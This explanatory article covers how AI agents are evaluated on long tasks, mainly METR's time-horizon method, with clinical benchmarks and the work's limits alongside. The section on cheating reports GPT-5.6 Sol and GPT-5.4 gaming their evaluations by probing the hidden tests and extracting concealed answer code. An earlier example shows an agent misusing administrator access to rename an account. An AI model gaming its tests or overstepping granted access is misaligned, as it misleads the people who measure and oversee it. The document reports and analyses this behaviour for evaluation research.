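# Evaluating AI agents on long tasks, from time horizons to sepsis care

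## What makes a task long, and what single-answer tests leave out

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and an action might be running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. Companies use agents to repair software and answer customers, and researchers have begun testing them on simulated patients. Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks and grading what it does. Researchers mostly tested earlier language models on single questions with known answers, and the best models now do very well on those. Long tasks are harder to test because each action depends on what earlier actions found or changed, and a model that could answer any question about a job may still fail to finish it.

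The best-known measure for long tasks is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR's tasks come mostly from software. A different kind of case is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospitals have to meet a set of treatment deadlines (the sepsis bundle) while the patient's condition changes from hour to hour. The same terms are needed to describe both kinds of task, and an example of one small failure introduces most of them.

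### One run, action by action

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated software company. Its instructions are to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent has an administrator's login. It opens the user administration page and renames its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sends its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 of its 98 actions, it reports that it is still waiting for a reply. The attempt ends after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Two of the results the agent receives along the way show evidence of the mistake, but it responds to neither.

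A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, tools and memory, carries out each action the model picks, returns the result and asks for the next action. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. This matters when reading scores because the same model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, according to *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026).

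A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or time-out. A model's behavior varies from run to run, so testers repeat each task. METR launches six runs per task.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the record of its own earlier steps. Developers measure it in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares context windows with books. Claude Opus 4.5 can take in 200,000 tokens, about three times the length of *The Great Gatsby*, and GPT-5.6 Sol can take in just over a million, more than the King James Old Testament.

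### Four quantities that go by the name of length

Whether the errand in the chat was a long task depends on what one counts. It took 98 actions, which is a lot, but only 22 minutes. The agent made just two changes outside itself, changing an account name and sending a misdirected message, and these caused the damage. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task. People mix up four quantities in particular.

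*Human task time* is how long a skilled person needs to do a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals with about five years' experience on average. Their tasks run from one second to 30 hours of human work. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. An agent that succeeds is usually several times quicker than a person. A time horizon counts the serial human labour an agent can replace, not the hours it can work alone, a common misreading that METR (2026) corrects in a note on the method's limits.

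*Elapsed time* is how long the task lasts on the clock, including waiting. A doctor who orders a blood test and repeats it four hours later may do ten minutes of work in a task that lasts all afternoon. Writing faster doesn't shorten the wait, and a person or a piece of software has to remember to repeat the test when the four hours are up.

The *number of steps*, which sounds like the simplest of the four, is hard to measure in practice. Chen and colleagues define it as the sequential decisions, actions or interactions that a task requires, but a tester can count only the steps an agent took, including its mistakes. Wang and colleagues observe that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. A long record is therefore sometimes only a sign that the agent had trouble. The number of steps also does not closely track how long a task takes a person. In AXRP's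 *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein estimated that agents take something like 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks, which take people hours. The agent in the company chat took 98 actions on an errand that a new employee could start with one message.

The last quantity is the *amount of text the agent must keep in view*. This normally grows with the number of steps, since every command and result is added to the record. Belcak and colleagues tested whether agents need that record by removing it. After each action, the model wrote a summary of the current state, and the harness started a new conversation from the task and the summary. The most text in view at any point in a task fell to a median of 7,000 to 9,000 tokens, while the longest full histories had reached 130,000 to 200,000. On 500 real bug reports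 from software projects, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4% this way and 84.4% with its whole history, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% and 70.0%. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 3.3 points without the full history and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 4.6.

So a task can involve many steps but little text, whereas finding one sentence hidden in half a million tokens involves few steps but a lot of text. The summaries do lose details, though, and Belcak and colleagues give their own counterexample. An agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and must later name the outcome of one of them will fail unless the harness also keeps a full, searchable record. A drug allergy that a patient mentions once, at noon, could be lost in much the same way, because nothing marks it as important until someone is about to give the drug.

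### Why a thousand problems are not one long task

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Searching a text of ten million words for hidden facts fails the same test, because a thousand people could each search ten thousand words independently.

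The rule distinguishes tasks by whether their steps depend on one another. In a set of 1,000 separate problems, a wrong answer to problem 400 doesn't affect the other 999. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Step 400 can fail because of something done in step 3, and a new worker taking over halfway through would first need to be told about the earlier work.

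Such tasks can be hard because they require expertise, as well as because their steps depend on one another. One of METR's tasks asks for two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. METR estimates that it would take a person hours, but Rein told AXRP that it requires expertise more than a long series of actions, since the solver has to know which published attack to adapt. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the rule against splitting may itself select for long tasks that need narrow knowledge. If that is right, an agent that fails an eight-hour task may have lost track of its work partway through, or it may never have known the necessary technique. Both are scored as the same failure, so evaluators need the record of the run to tell which occurred.

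### The exam question and the afternoon

Medical exam questions are very different from long tasks. A typical question describes a 71-year-old woman with a urinary catheter, a fever, a blood pressure of 84/50 and a high lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen. The candidate must choose which of four treatments comes next. The question includes every relevant fact and few irrelevant ones. The candidate answers only once, and the answer doesn't change the patient's condition.

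The same woman could instead be on a ward at one in the afternoon, where a nurse mentions that she seems muddled. Nobody has measured her lactate, so someone must think to order the test and notice when the result arrives. Her penicillin allergy is recorded in a letter from another hospital. The doctor takes blood for culture, starts an antibiotic and fluids, and goes to see someone else. At half past two her blood pressure has risen. By four it has fallen again, and someone who knows how much fluid she has already had needs to change the plan that was right at two.

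Single-answer accuracy is the share of separate questions that a model answers correctly when it gets all the needed information at once. Most standard medical benchmarks measure this. *CLExEval* (2026) describes them as having complete inputs and fixed answer keys. *ClinEnv* (2026) criticises them for equating competence with retrieving knowledge, without requiring a model to gather information or commit to a decision under uncertainty. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) considers them useful tests of factual recall, explanation and breadth across specialties and languages, but says a high score doesn't show that an agent can handle a changing situation or tell when to call for help.

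*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measures how much those high scores depend on giving the model the facts, using 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one version, the model received the whole case (history, examination, test results and images) and named a diagnosis. In the other, it began with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming, and had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient or order tests. The patient answered only what the model asked, and a separate program returned only test results that the original doctors had documented.

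All seven models scored lower when they had to find the facts themselves than when they were given the full case, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna fell from 83.9% to 47.4%, and from first place to third. Some of the drop comes from the comparison itself, since a full case can contain the biopsy that reveals the diagnosis. But Ravenda and colleagues also took the transcripts of the best questioner, GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its diagnoses and had the other models finish the cases. Llama 4 Scout rose from 23.6% to 48.0% with no change in its medical knowledge, so its low score had come largely from the questions it asked. The absolute scores deserve less weight because they count partly correct diagnoses as successes, another language model did the grading, and the seven did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

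Even this test covers only the start of the afternoon. The patient's condition doesn't change, results come back immediately, treatments have no effect, and the encounter ends with a diagnosis, which is roughly when the work on a ward begins. *Asclepius* (2026) finds the same limits in earlier interactive clinical tests, which follow one patient, don't simulate the passage of time, and grade mainly the diagnosis.

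### Loss of thread and sustained performance

Work on the ward requires sustained performance, which means doing every required part of a long task correctly and on time until the task is over. An agent can fail at this through loss of thread, which means that as the task goes on, it stops following its goal or instructions, or loses track of the task's true state. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) divides that state into the requirements to satisfy, the actions already done, the things produced and the facts discovered.

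Testers can compare what an agent reports with the actual state of the files or the chat, count repeated actions and broken instructions, and look for evidence that the agent had but did not use. Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs from six systems, most of them teams of agents answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because all 95 runs failed, the figures cannot show how often agents ignore such evidence and still succeed. Testers also can't tell from a log why an agent acted as it did. The agent in the company chat may have forgotten the name of the person it wrote to, or may never have registered it, and the log would contain the same 81 reports of waiting in either case.

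The end state is the easiest part of sustained performance to check. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that announces it has booked a flight. The tester should look for the reservation in the airline's database rather than rely on the announcement. But checking the end state is not enough. Wang and colleagues specify a task by an outcome *G* that must hold at the end, conditions *I* that must hold throughout, a set *A* of permitted actions and a budget *B*. An agent completes the task if *G* holds, but completes it within the rules only if every action also belongs to *A* and the conditions in *I* hold throughout. Suppose the wrong colleague had known where the repository was, and the agent had copied it and started the server. *G* would hold, and a test that checked only the server would pass the run even though the agent had renamed an administrator's account.

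A tester can use timestamps to check whether an antibiotic was given by three o'clock, but whether it was the right antibiotic is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's standard for a good test task is that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict, which is hard to meet when a patient's condition keeps changing. The tester must also decide when the task ends. An exam question ends when it is answered, but the woman on the ward still needs monitoring at six, so a test that stops at five would not penalise an agent that never takes her next blood pressure.

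## How a time horizon is estimated

Each of METR's software tasks ends when the agent submits its work or uses up its allowance of tokens and time, so evaluators don't have to decide when it is over, as they do with a patient's treatment. A program then grades the result. METR combines the grades from a couple of hundred tasks into a single length of time, the time horizon. To do this, it has to decide whose working times to average, how much each task should count, and how to treat an agent that cheats. The decision about cheating alone can move one model's estimate from 11 hours to more than 270.

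### Choosing the tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled METR's first suite, released in March 2025, from 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research problems have a fixed length of eight hours. The other 66 were single steps that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds. The suite includes these short tasks because old models fail at nearly everything longer. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a time horizon of two seconds.

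In the middle of the range, a one-minute task is to give a simple fact from Wikipedia, and a nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a task that takes people 56 minutes, the agent has to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples and write a program that does the conversion.

A program has to be able to score every task. Many tasks are pass or fail. Others produce a graded score, which Kwa and colleagues converted to pass or fail by setting a pass mark at the human level. An agent that scores just below the mark gets no credit. For HCAST, the mark was the target score that people were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

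### Timing people

METR hires professionals, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They are new to each project, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

For the first suite, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only successful attempts count towards a task's time. On the longer collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts (51%) succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 on the very short tasks. Averaging only the successful attempts makes a task look shorter than it is if the people who give up tend to be those who would have needed longest. The paid professionals' success rate on the longer collections was close to the 50% standard, though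 this comparison is loose because their rate pools tasks of every length.

METR averages the successful times with the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three people finish a task in 40, 60 and 180 minutes, the slowest time pulls the ordinary average up to 93 minutes. The geometric mean is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 180, or about 76 minutes. With the geometric mean, someone who takes twice as long as usual and someone who takes half as long cancel out, which suits a method that works in doublings throughout.

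Kwa and colleagues had human times for 148 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for another 21. Estimates are much more common among the longest tasks. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the results depend on a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. Curve-fitting cannot correct for that. The objection is strongest for the long tasks, where the human time is usually an estimate and where the newest models' horizons now fall.

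### Running the agent and checking for cheats

METR's staff first use a small development set of tasks to choose a harness for the model and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then move to a separate, larger test set, so that their adjustments aren't tailored to the tasks that count. Kwa and colleagues gave each agent about eight runs per task. METR now does six, for a total of roughly 1,000 runs per model. In theory these take a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to read some of the runs.

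Evaluators read the records of an agent's runs to check whether it failed only because its token allowance was too small, or passed by cheating. In its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR looks for suspicious runs by searching the records with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several reviewers then examine those runs and correct the scores. Under the standard rule, a run in which the agent cheated counts as a failure.

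After that, each task has a human time and each agent has a success rate on it. But some tasks are closely related, such as a dozen variations on the same data-conversion problem, and an agent that is good at one will probably be good at the rest. Kwa and colleagues therefore weighted each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family has four times the influence of a task with no relatives, rather than 16 times.

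### Fitting the curve

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. Averaged over models, the logarithm of human task time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in success rates, according to Kwa and colleagues. That regularity makes a single number possible. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))}$$

Here *t* is a task's human task time, and *p(t)* is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds at a task of that length. For each agent, the fit estimates *h*, the 50% time horizon, and *b*, which determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are to base 2, so the difference between them is the number of doublings between the task and the horizon. (Kwa and colleagues don't specify the base, but another base would only rescale *b*.) When *t* equals *h*, the difference is zero, exp(0)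 is 1 and the formula gives one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon.

For an agent with *h* = 120 minutes and *b* = 0.6, a 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the formula gives a success probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 480-minute task, a working day for a person, is two doublings longer, so reversing the sign gives 23%. The agent should succeed at about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.6), or 0.55, so success declines gradually, with no sudden drop at two hours.

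To find the 80% horizon, set *p(t)* to 0.8 and solve for *t*. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, which is a factor of about 5, so the 80% horizon is near 24 minutes. (The same curve puts the 99% horizon at 36 seconds, and METR does not publish such figures because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.)

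The models in the first paper had 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap varies because *b* differs between agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. That is nearly an elevenfold gap, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.4. Its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so its record 50% horizon came entirely from longer tasks at which it succeeded some of the time.

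The curve *p(t)* gives an agent's average success rate across tasks of length *t*, not its chance of succeeding on any particular one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For most tasks near its horizon, running GPT-5 again would not have changed the result.

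This spread follows from how METR measures difficulty. The method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams and which estimates a question's difficulty from who gets it wrong. METR instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans. This lets it express the horizon in convenient units of time, but two tasks with the same human time count as equally hard even when one is trivial for a language model and the other is nearly impossible. The curve also fits less well between the single-step tasks of under a minute and the longer HCAST tasks, where success rates jump.

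### Confidence intervals and the top of the suite

METR's horizon estimate depends on which tasks it used. To estimate how much it would vary with other tasks, Kwa and colleagues used the bootstrap, which simulates a new set of tasks by drawing at random from the existing ones. They drew task families with replacement, so some families could appear more than once and others not at all. They then drew tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fitted the curve again to get a new horizon. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the horizons as the confidence interval.

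The errors for different models tend to go in the same direction. If a suite contains tasks that suit language models, for example, every model's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the rate of growth more than any single model's horizon. The intervals also don't account for errors in the estimates of how long people need, because the bootstrap resamples families, tasks and runs but keeps each task's human time fixed.

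The interval becomes very wide when an agent solves almost everything, because finding the 50% point depends on seeing where the agent starts to fail. Suppose an agent fails at only three or four of the longest tasks. Some of the random draws will leave out most of those tasks, and the curves for those draws will barely fall. They will cross 50% far beyond the longest task, at a point that depends on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on any result. If the agent never failed, a larger *h* would always fit the data at least as well, so there would be no upper limit. The lower end of the interval remains stable because hundreds of successes on shorter tasks rule out a short horizon.

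Claude Opus 4.6 brought METR close to this point in February 2026. METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting an error on 3 March. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. An agent that can do half of all five-hour tasks would be useful in quite different ways from one that can do half of all 66-hour tasks, and METR could not tell from the data which it had.

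The error was in the regularization, a penalty that analysts add to a fit to discourage extreme values. The penalty usually favours a flatter curve, which makes little difference when an agent's successes and failures surround the 50% point but matters a great deal when nearly all of its results lie above it. For example, if an agent succeeds at 75% of four-hour tasks and has tried nothing longer, its curve reaches 50% at about 12 hours with a slope of *b* = 0.7, and at about 14 hours with a slightly flatter slope of *b* = 0.6. These numbers are invented, not taken from METR's fit, but they show how a technical setting can change a horizon by hours without any change in what the agent did. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had found that the growth trend was not sensitive to regularization, but the best models at that time still failed at plenty of tasks.

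### Time Horizon 1.1

METR had already tried to extend the suite's range in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in some cases because a task was confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These changes narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Its upper end had been about 21 hours, or 4.4 times the estimate, which METR had attributed to noise from limited data. On the new suite, the upper end was 2.3 times the estimate.

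METR also moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To check whether the switch affected results, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, a difference that was not statistically significant. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs, and only a small share from the software.

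The new tasks changed the estimates in a pattern. These are the 50% horizons, in minutes, for some of the models that METR measured on both suites:

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

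The second suite lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, so progress looks faster. METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. In the first paper, this gave 207 days, or about seven months, for the period since 2019. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the first suite and 131 on the second. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the first suite and 89 on the second.

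The models had not changed, but METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it says happens when a collection is updated without a strict rule for what belongs in it. Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so they should agree more closely than two independent samples would. A doubling time therefore depends on the collection of tasks as well as the models. The two suites' doubling times since 2023 differ by 34 days, which gives a rough idea of how much the collection matters.

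The extra room did not last long. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post from March 2026, a METR employee had already doubted that colleagues could create enough new software tasks of a similar kind to measure agents through the end of the year. The employee guessed that if they could, the horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

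### When the agent cheats

A suite with few hard tasks left is especially vulnerable to cheating, because a handful of runs on the longest tasks determine where the curve drops. METR ran into this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested on the same basic harness. On one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests used to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

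METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

It does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard result would place GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6. The most generous result would put the model's time horizon at nearly seven working weeks.

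The estimated horizon depends on how cheating runs are counted. In an invented example, an agent makes ten runs at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. With *b* fixed at 0.6 and no other data, its horizon is 6 hours if the cheating runs count as failures (a 30% success rate), 16 hours if they are excluded (50%) and 43 hours if they count as successes (70%). The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was much wider because counting its cheating runs as successes left few failures anywhere in the suite. The longest tasks in the original suite take people 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation beyond any work the agent did.

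Each treatment has a drawback. Counting a run as a success when the agent stole the answer credits it with a task it hasn't done, so the horizon measures the test's security as much as the agent's skill. Counting the run as a failure can underestimate ability, since the agent might have solved the task honestly if it had found nothing to exploit. Leaving the runs out would be neutral if agents cheated equally often on tasks they could do and tasks they couldn't, but an agent may well be more likely to cheat where it is stuck, and then the remaining runs make it look better than it is. In this case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which widened the interval until its upper end reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

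The standard rule seems the best of the three for testing whether an agent can do what someone asked. It depends on detecting cheating, because a run that fools the reviewers still counts as a success. METR also believes that the task wording and the harness instructions affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could get a different horizon from the same model by writing the rules more clearly.

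GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case, but METR had already seen exploits raise the time horizon of the earlier GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count. Counting exploits multiplied GPT-5.4's horizon by 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR had no usable horizon, so it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

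### The harder tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, not the full working week that some news reports described.

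METR's update includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR also set some tasks that require judgement, and its staff had to grade those results themselves.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold for the first paper's seven months. At about 110 days, it falls between the two estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, which are 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Comparing the horizons themselves gives a similar result. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and reaching 27 hours over 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The two horizons come from different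 task suites, so this is only a rough check, but it would have exposed a large discrepancy. The March forecast of more than 100 hours by the end of the year looks too high, at least for public models on the tasks that METR managed to build.

The weak point of the measurement is the human completion times. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that these are mostly estimates in the new suite. This is understandable, since timing three people on a 40-hour task would take three working weeks and some of them would probably fail. But METR expresses the horizon in human time, so its unit of measurement is now largely a matter of expert opinion.

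According to the formula, if those estimates were all twice the true time, every horizon would also be twice its true length, and 27 hours would really be 13.5. The doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying all the horizons by a constant moves the line up without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that the trend would still matter if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten. At the current pace, a tenfold error amounts to 3.3 doublings, which take about a year.

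Errors that grow with task length would do more harm. Suppose estimators judge four-hour tasks correctly but tend to estimate 20-hour tasks at 40 hours. As models improve, their horizons move into the range where the estimates are inflated, and the measured doubling time becomes shorter than the real one. A bias in the other direction would hide some of the progress. METR could check for either bias by timing people on a sample of the longest tasks and comparing the results with its estimates, but each comparison would take at least a week of a skilled person's time.

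## Does a time horizon predict performance in real work?

METR measures horizons on software tasks that have clear instructions and that a program can grade. A 27-hour horizon on those tasks is weak evidence about what the same agent could do in a bank or a hospital, or even in a software company where requests are vague and a colleague has to approve the result. METR has studied some of these cases. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have also published figures on how often agents finish tasks assigned by the companies' own staff, and the success rates are well below what one would expect from METR's horizons.

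### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applies the same curve to nine existing benchmarks, mostly from outside METR's own suite. METR ran almost no new experiments for it. It chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading agents and offered some way to estimate how long each task takes a person. Often nobody had timed people on every task, so METR pieced the times together from whatever was available:

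| Benchmark | Work it tests | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | Estimates that OpenAI collected, for an engineer who knows the code |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer by looking at the screen | Lengths of recorded demonstrations, adjusted for people's failures |
| WebArena | Carrying out tasks on websites | Published records of people doing the tasks |
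| Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | Estimated shares of a three-hour exam |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | The METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself |

The OSWorld adjustment lengthens task times to account for how often people fail. People succeeded at 72% of the tasks, so a ten-minute demonstration counts as about 14 minutes. The SWE-bench times aren't directly comparable with METR's own times, which come from people new to each project.

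Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage per agent, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon *h* and the slope *b*. In those cases METR assumed *b* was 0.6, the average on its software tasks, and searched for the *h* at which the curve predicted the agent's actual score.

The shortcut works best when an agent's horizon is close to the typical task length. In a made-up benchmark with equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes, an agent that scores 50% has a horizon of 4 minutes, whatever the slope *b*. An agent that scores 90% has a horizon of 77 minutes if *b* is 0.6, but more than 13 hours if *b* is 0.3. METR warns of this kind of error when a horizon is far from the typical task length. On its own software tasks, where METR could compare the shortcut with the full method, the two horizons were usually within 25% of each other and never differed by a factor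 of two.

METR's software results were fairly typical of intellectual work. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming puzzles, and these were doubling every two to six months. On visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a couple of minutes. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, so poor tools may explain part of the difference. METR doubts that this explains the gap on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying code.

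Computer use was about two years behind software work but improving about as fast. A fifty-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take nearly two years at four months each, so the two-minute figure for computer use would quickly go out of date. Tesla's self-driving software was improving far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. In a later note on the limits of its method, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best software horizons were several hours.

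A time horizon has no clear meaning in some kinds of work, because longer tasks aren't much harder. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if most models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. In the clearest case, the video benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put the model's horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, but a person with playback controls can find the answer without watching the whole video.

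METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of video length. It ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions labeled with the relevant parts of each video. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

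The results on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, are harder to explain. A job's price should rise with the hours an engineer would spend on it, but OpenAI's model o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. The METR note's author still doesn't know why.

### Messy tasks and work that people have to grade

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues listed five differences in their first paper, and Witkin bases his first objection on them. A program can score every task. No task involves other autonomous agents, and few require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly. A single mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

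Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task of a minute or more on them. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result, because the messier half is closer to what software engineers do.

METR accepts the premise, describing its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour and acknowledging that agents did worse on the messier ones. It again argues that the growth rate matters more than any single model's horizon. That is reasonable if agents improve about as fast on messy work as on clean work, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular job today. Witkin's 30% is hard to translate into a horizon, though, because messy tasks may also be longer than the rest, and the models in question date from March 2025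 or earlier.

Automatic grading causes a separate problem. In follow-up work, METR found that agents score substantially lower when graders assess the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. For example, a function that an agent adds to a program might pass an automatic test on twenty inputs, but the program's maintainer might read the code and reject it because it duplicates existing code or is too hard for others to follow. The function would count as a success in the time horizon, although it still needs work.

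Training may widen the difference. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for correct solutions, and METR points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. Models therefore get a lot of practice at the kind of task METR sets. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which it admits is hard.

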